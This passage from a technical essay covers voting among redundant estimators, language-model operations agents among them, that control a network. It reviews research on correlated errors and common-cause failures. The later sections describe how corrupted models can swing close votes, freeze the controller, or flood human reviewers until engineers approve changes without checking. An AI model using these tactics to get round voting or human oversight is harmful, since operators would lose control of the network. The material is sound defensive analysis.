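*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) notes that their general method took exponential time, but faster methods now exist. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) describes one that needs roughly *n*/*ε*² batches for *n* categories, where *ε* is the fraction of sources that are hostile. With ten categories and a tenth of the sources hostile, it needs around 1,000 batches. An operator with 20 collectors could divide each one's records into 50 batches, since the theory already allows hostile batches to work together.

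A small *η* is the harder condition for a network to meet. If video makes up 30 per cent of the flows at some honest sites and 70 per cent at others, any single estimate of the share will be wrong by at least 20 percentage points at some sites, and measuring for longer cannot remove this error.

Konstantinov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied the same situation for classifiers. There are *N* sources with *m* labelled records each, and a fraction *α*, less than half, are hostile. All honest sources draw from the same distribution. Let *d* measure how complex the possible classifiers are. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learned classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible one by at most

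√(*d*/((1 − *α*)*Nm*)) + *α*√(*d*/*m*).

The first term is the usual error from having limited data, and the second is the most error that the hostile sources can add. Adding collectors reduces only the first term. To halve the second, the operator needs four times as many records from each collector. Both terms approach zero as *m* grows, but if the attacker could corrupt a fixed share of records from every source, some error would remain however much data the operator collected.

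These results allow one model to learn from the whole network, but they assume that honest sources resemble each other, and they limit only the average error, while an attacker may care about a single decision. The vote doesn't need that assumption, and the operator can calculate its guarantee for each decision by counting votes, but the guarantee may be zero when the vote is close.

### One shared component can undo the benefit

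Counting corrupted models does not indicate how likely a corrupted majority is. Suppose an attacker or a fault corrupts each of five collectors with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are bad is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Suppose that all five depend on one component, such as a telemetry database, which fails with probability 0.02. When it fails, all five are wrong. The probability rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.028. This is a common-cause failure, and extra collectors hardly help against it.

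| Collectors | False majority if independent | False majority with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |

Five collectors with the shared component are no better than three without it. The risk can never fall below 2 per cent, so beyond five collectors the operator should spend money on the database rather than on more collectors. The risk from an attacker is higher than the table shows, because an attacker who can choose a target will choose the component that all the collectors share.

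### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

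Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot one of the two angles that indicate a line.

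Some proponents of the method, mainly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and former students, objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that their own experiments had not found the problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which figures existed. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, although different faults can also defeat a vote by making programs fail on the same input. The reply is convincing on these points, and a later NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The original claim was modest, since it concerned one program and did not imply that voting is useless.

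Voting did help. According to the reply, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million, given their individual failure rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115, and many of the shared faults came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that a vote of five programs achieved 44 per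 cent of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all five.

Separately trained network models resemble these programs. The models may learn from different collectors, but they usually share the training code, the choice of input features and the definition of an anomaly, so a mistake in any of these affects every model.

Testing can reveal a large dependence between estimators but cannot rule out a small one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability. If *n* tests produce no false majority, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of a false majority is below about 3/*n*. Showing that this probability is below one in a million takes about three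 million tests, or more than 28 years of decisions at five-minute intervals.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using several language models as operations agents does not provide fully separate opinions, because their errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

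Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. If *k* voters have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent voters. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

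A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

For two estimators with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong as

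*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two estimators that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will both be wrong 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong 3.7 per cent of the time, and disagreement will expose 63 per cent of each estimator's mistakes instead of 90 per cent.

Pairing models from different companies does not reliably reduce the share of false claims that both accept. In one comparison, such pairs had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the share fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much.

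Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. An operator could similarly ask agents whether link A is busier than link B and whether it is less busy. But the check misses a model that answers yes to the false claim and no to the true one, as a model relying on false telemetry probably would.

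### What to do when the estimators disagree

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the models disagree. The simplest rule is to follow the majority, but the operator can also require more votes before the controller changes anything. The table shows how many compromised models a group of nine can withstand if all the rest agree.

| Votes needed for a change | Corrupted models that can force a false change | Corrupted models that can block a correct change |
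|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Majority voting keeps the network running without delay, but an attacker who controls only a few models can exploit it by waiting for a close decision. If a link is near the load at which the controller reroutes traffic, eight honest models may split 4 to 4, and a single corrupted model then decides the vote. The attacker can also bring the link near that load by sending real traffic. Another option is to cause trouble in a part of the network that only two models can see, and rely on the other seven to outvote them. The software should therefore record which collectors were in the minority and alert an engineer if the same ones keep losing.

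Another response is to hold the last configuration until the models agree. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that went to a safe state when results disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much for too long. It could do so because the crew had backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when results disagreed.

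A network cannot safely stop and wait, since traffic keeps arriving and an old configuration may no longer suit it. If changes require seven votes, an attacker with three corrupted models can freeze the controller just before a busy evening or a planned cable cut. An attacker who has already got one bad change accepted can also use disagreement to keep it in place. It would help to set a time limit on the freeze, after which the controller switches to a configuration that engineers have prepared and tested for a wide range of loads. During the freeze, routers should continue to send traffic around broken links by themselves.

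The operator can also refer disagreements to a person, who may know about a new customer or a planned repair that no model has seen. An attacker can exploit this by causing too many disagreements to investigate. A controller that makes a decision every minute makes 1,440 a day. If the models disagree on 1 per cent of these and each case takes ten minutes to investigate, an engineer spends about 2.4 hours a day on them. If an attacker raises the rate to 10 per cent, the work takes 24 hours a day, and tired engineers will start approving changes without checking them. Until the engineer answers, the controller must still either follow the majority or hold.

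The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A majority is probably good enough for a small change that the controller can reverse in a minute. For a change that moves a large share of the network's traffic, it is safer to require more votes and hold while an engineer looks at the readings behind both sides. Engineers should also check a random sample of unanimous decisions, because all the models can make the same mistake. Kohli's nine models were wrong 9 per cent of the time when they all agreed.
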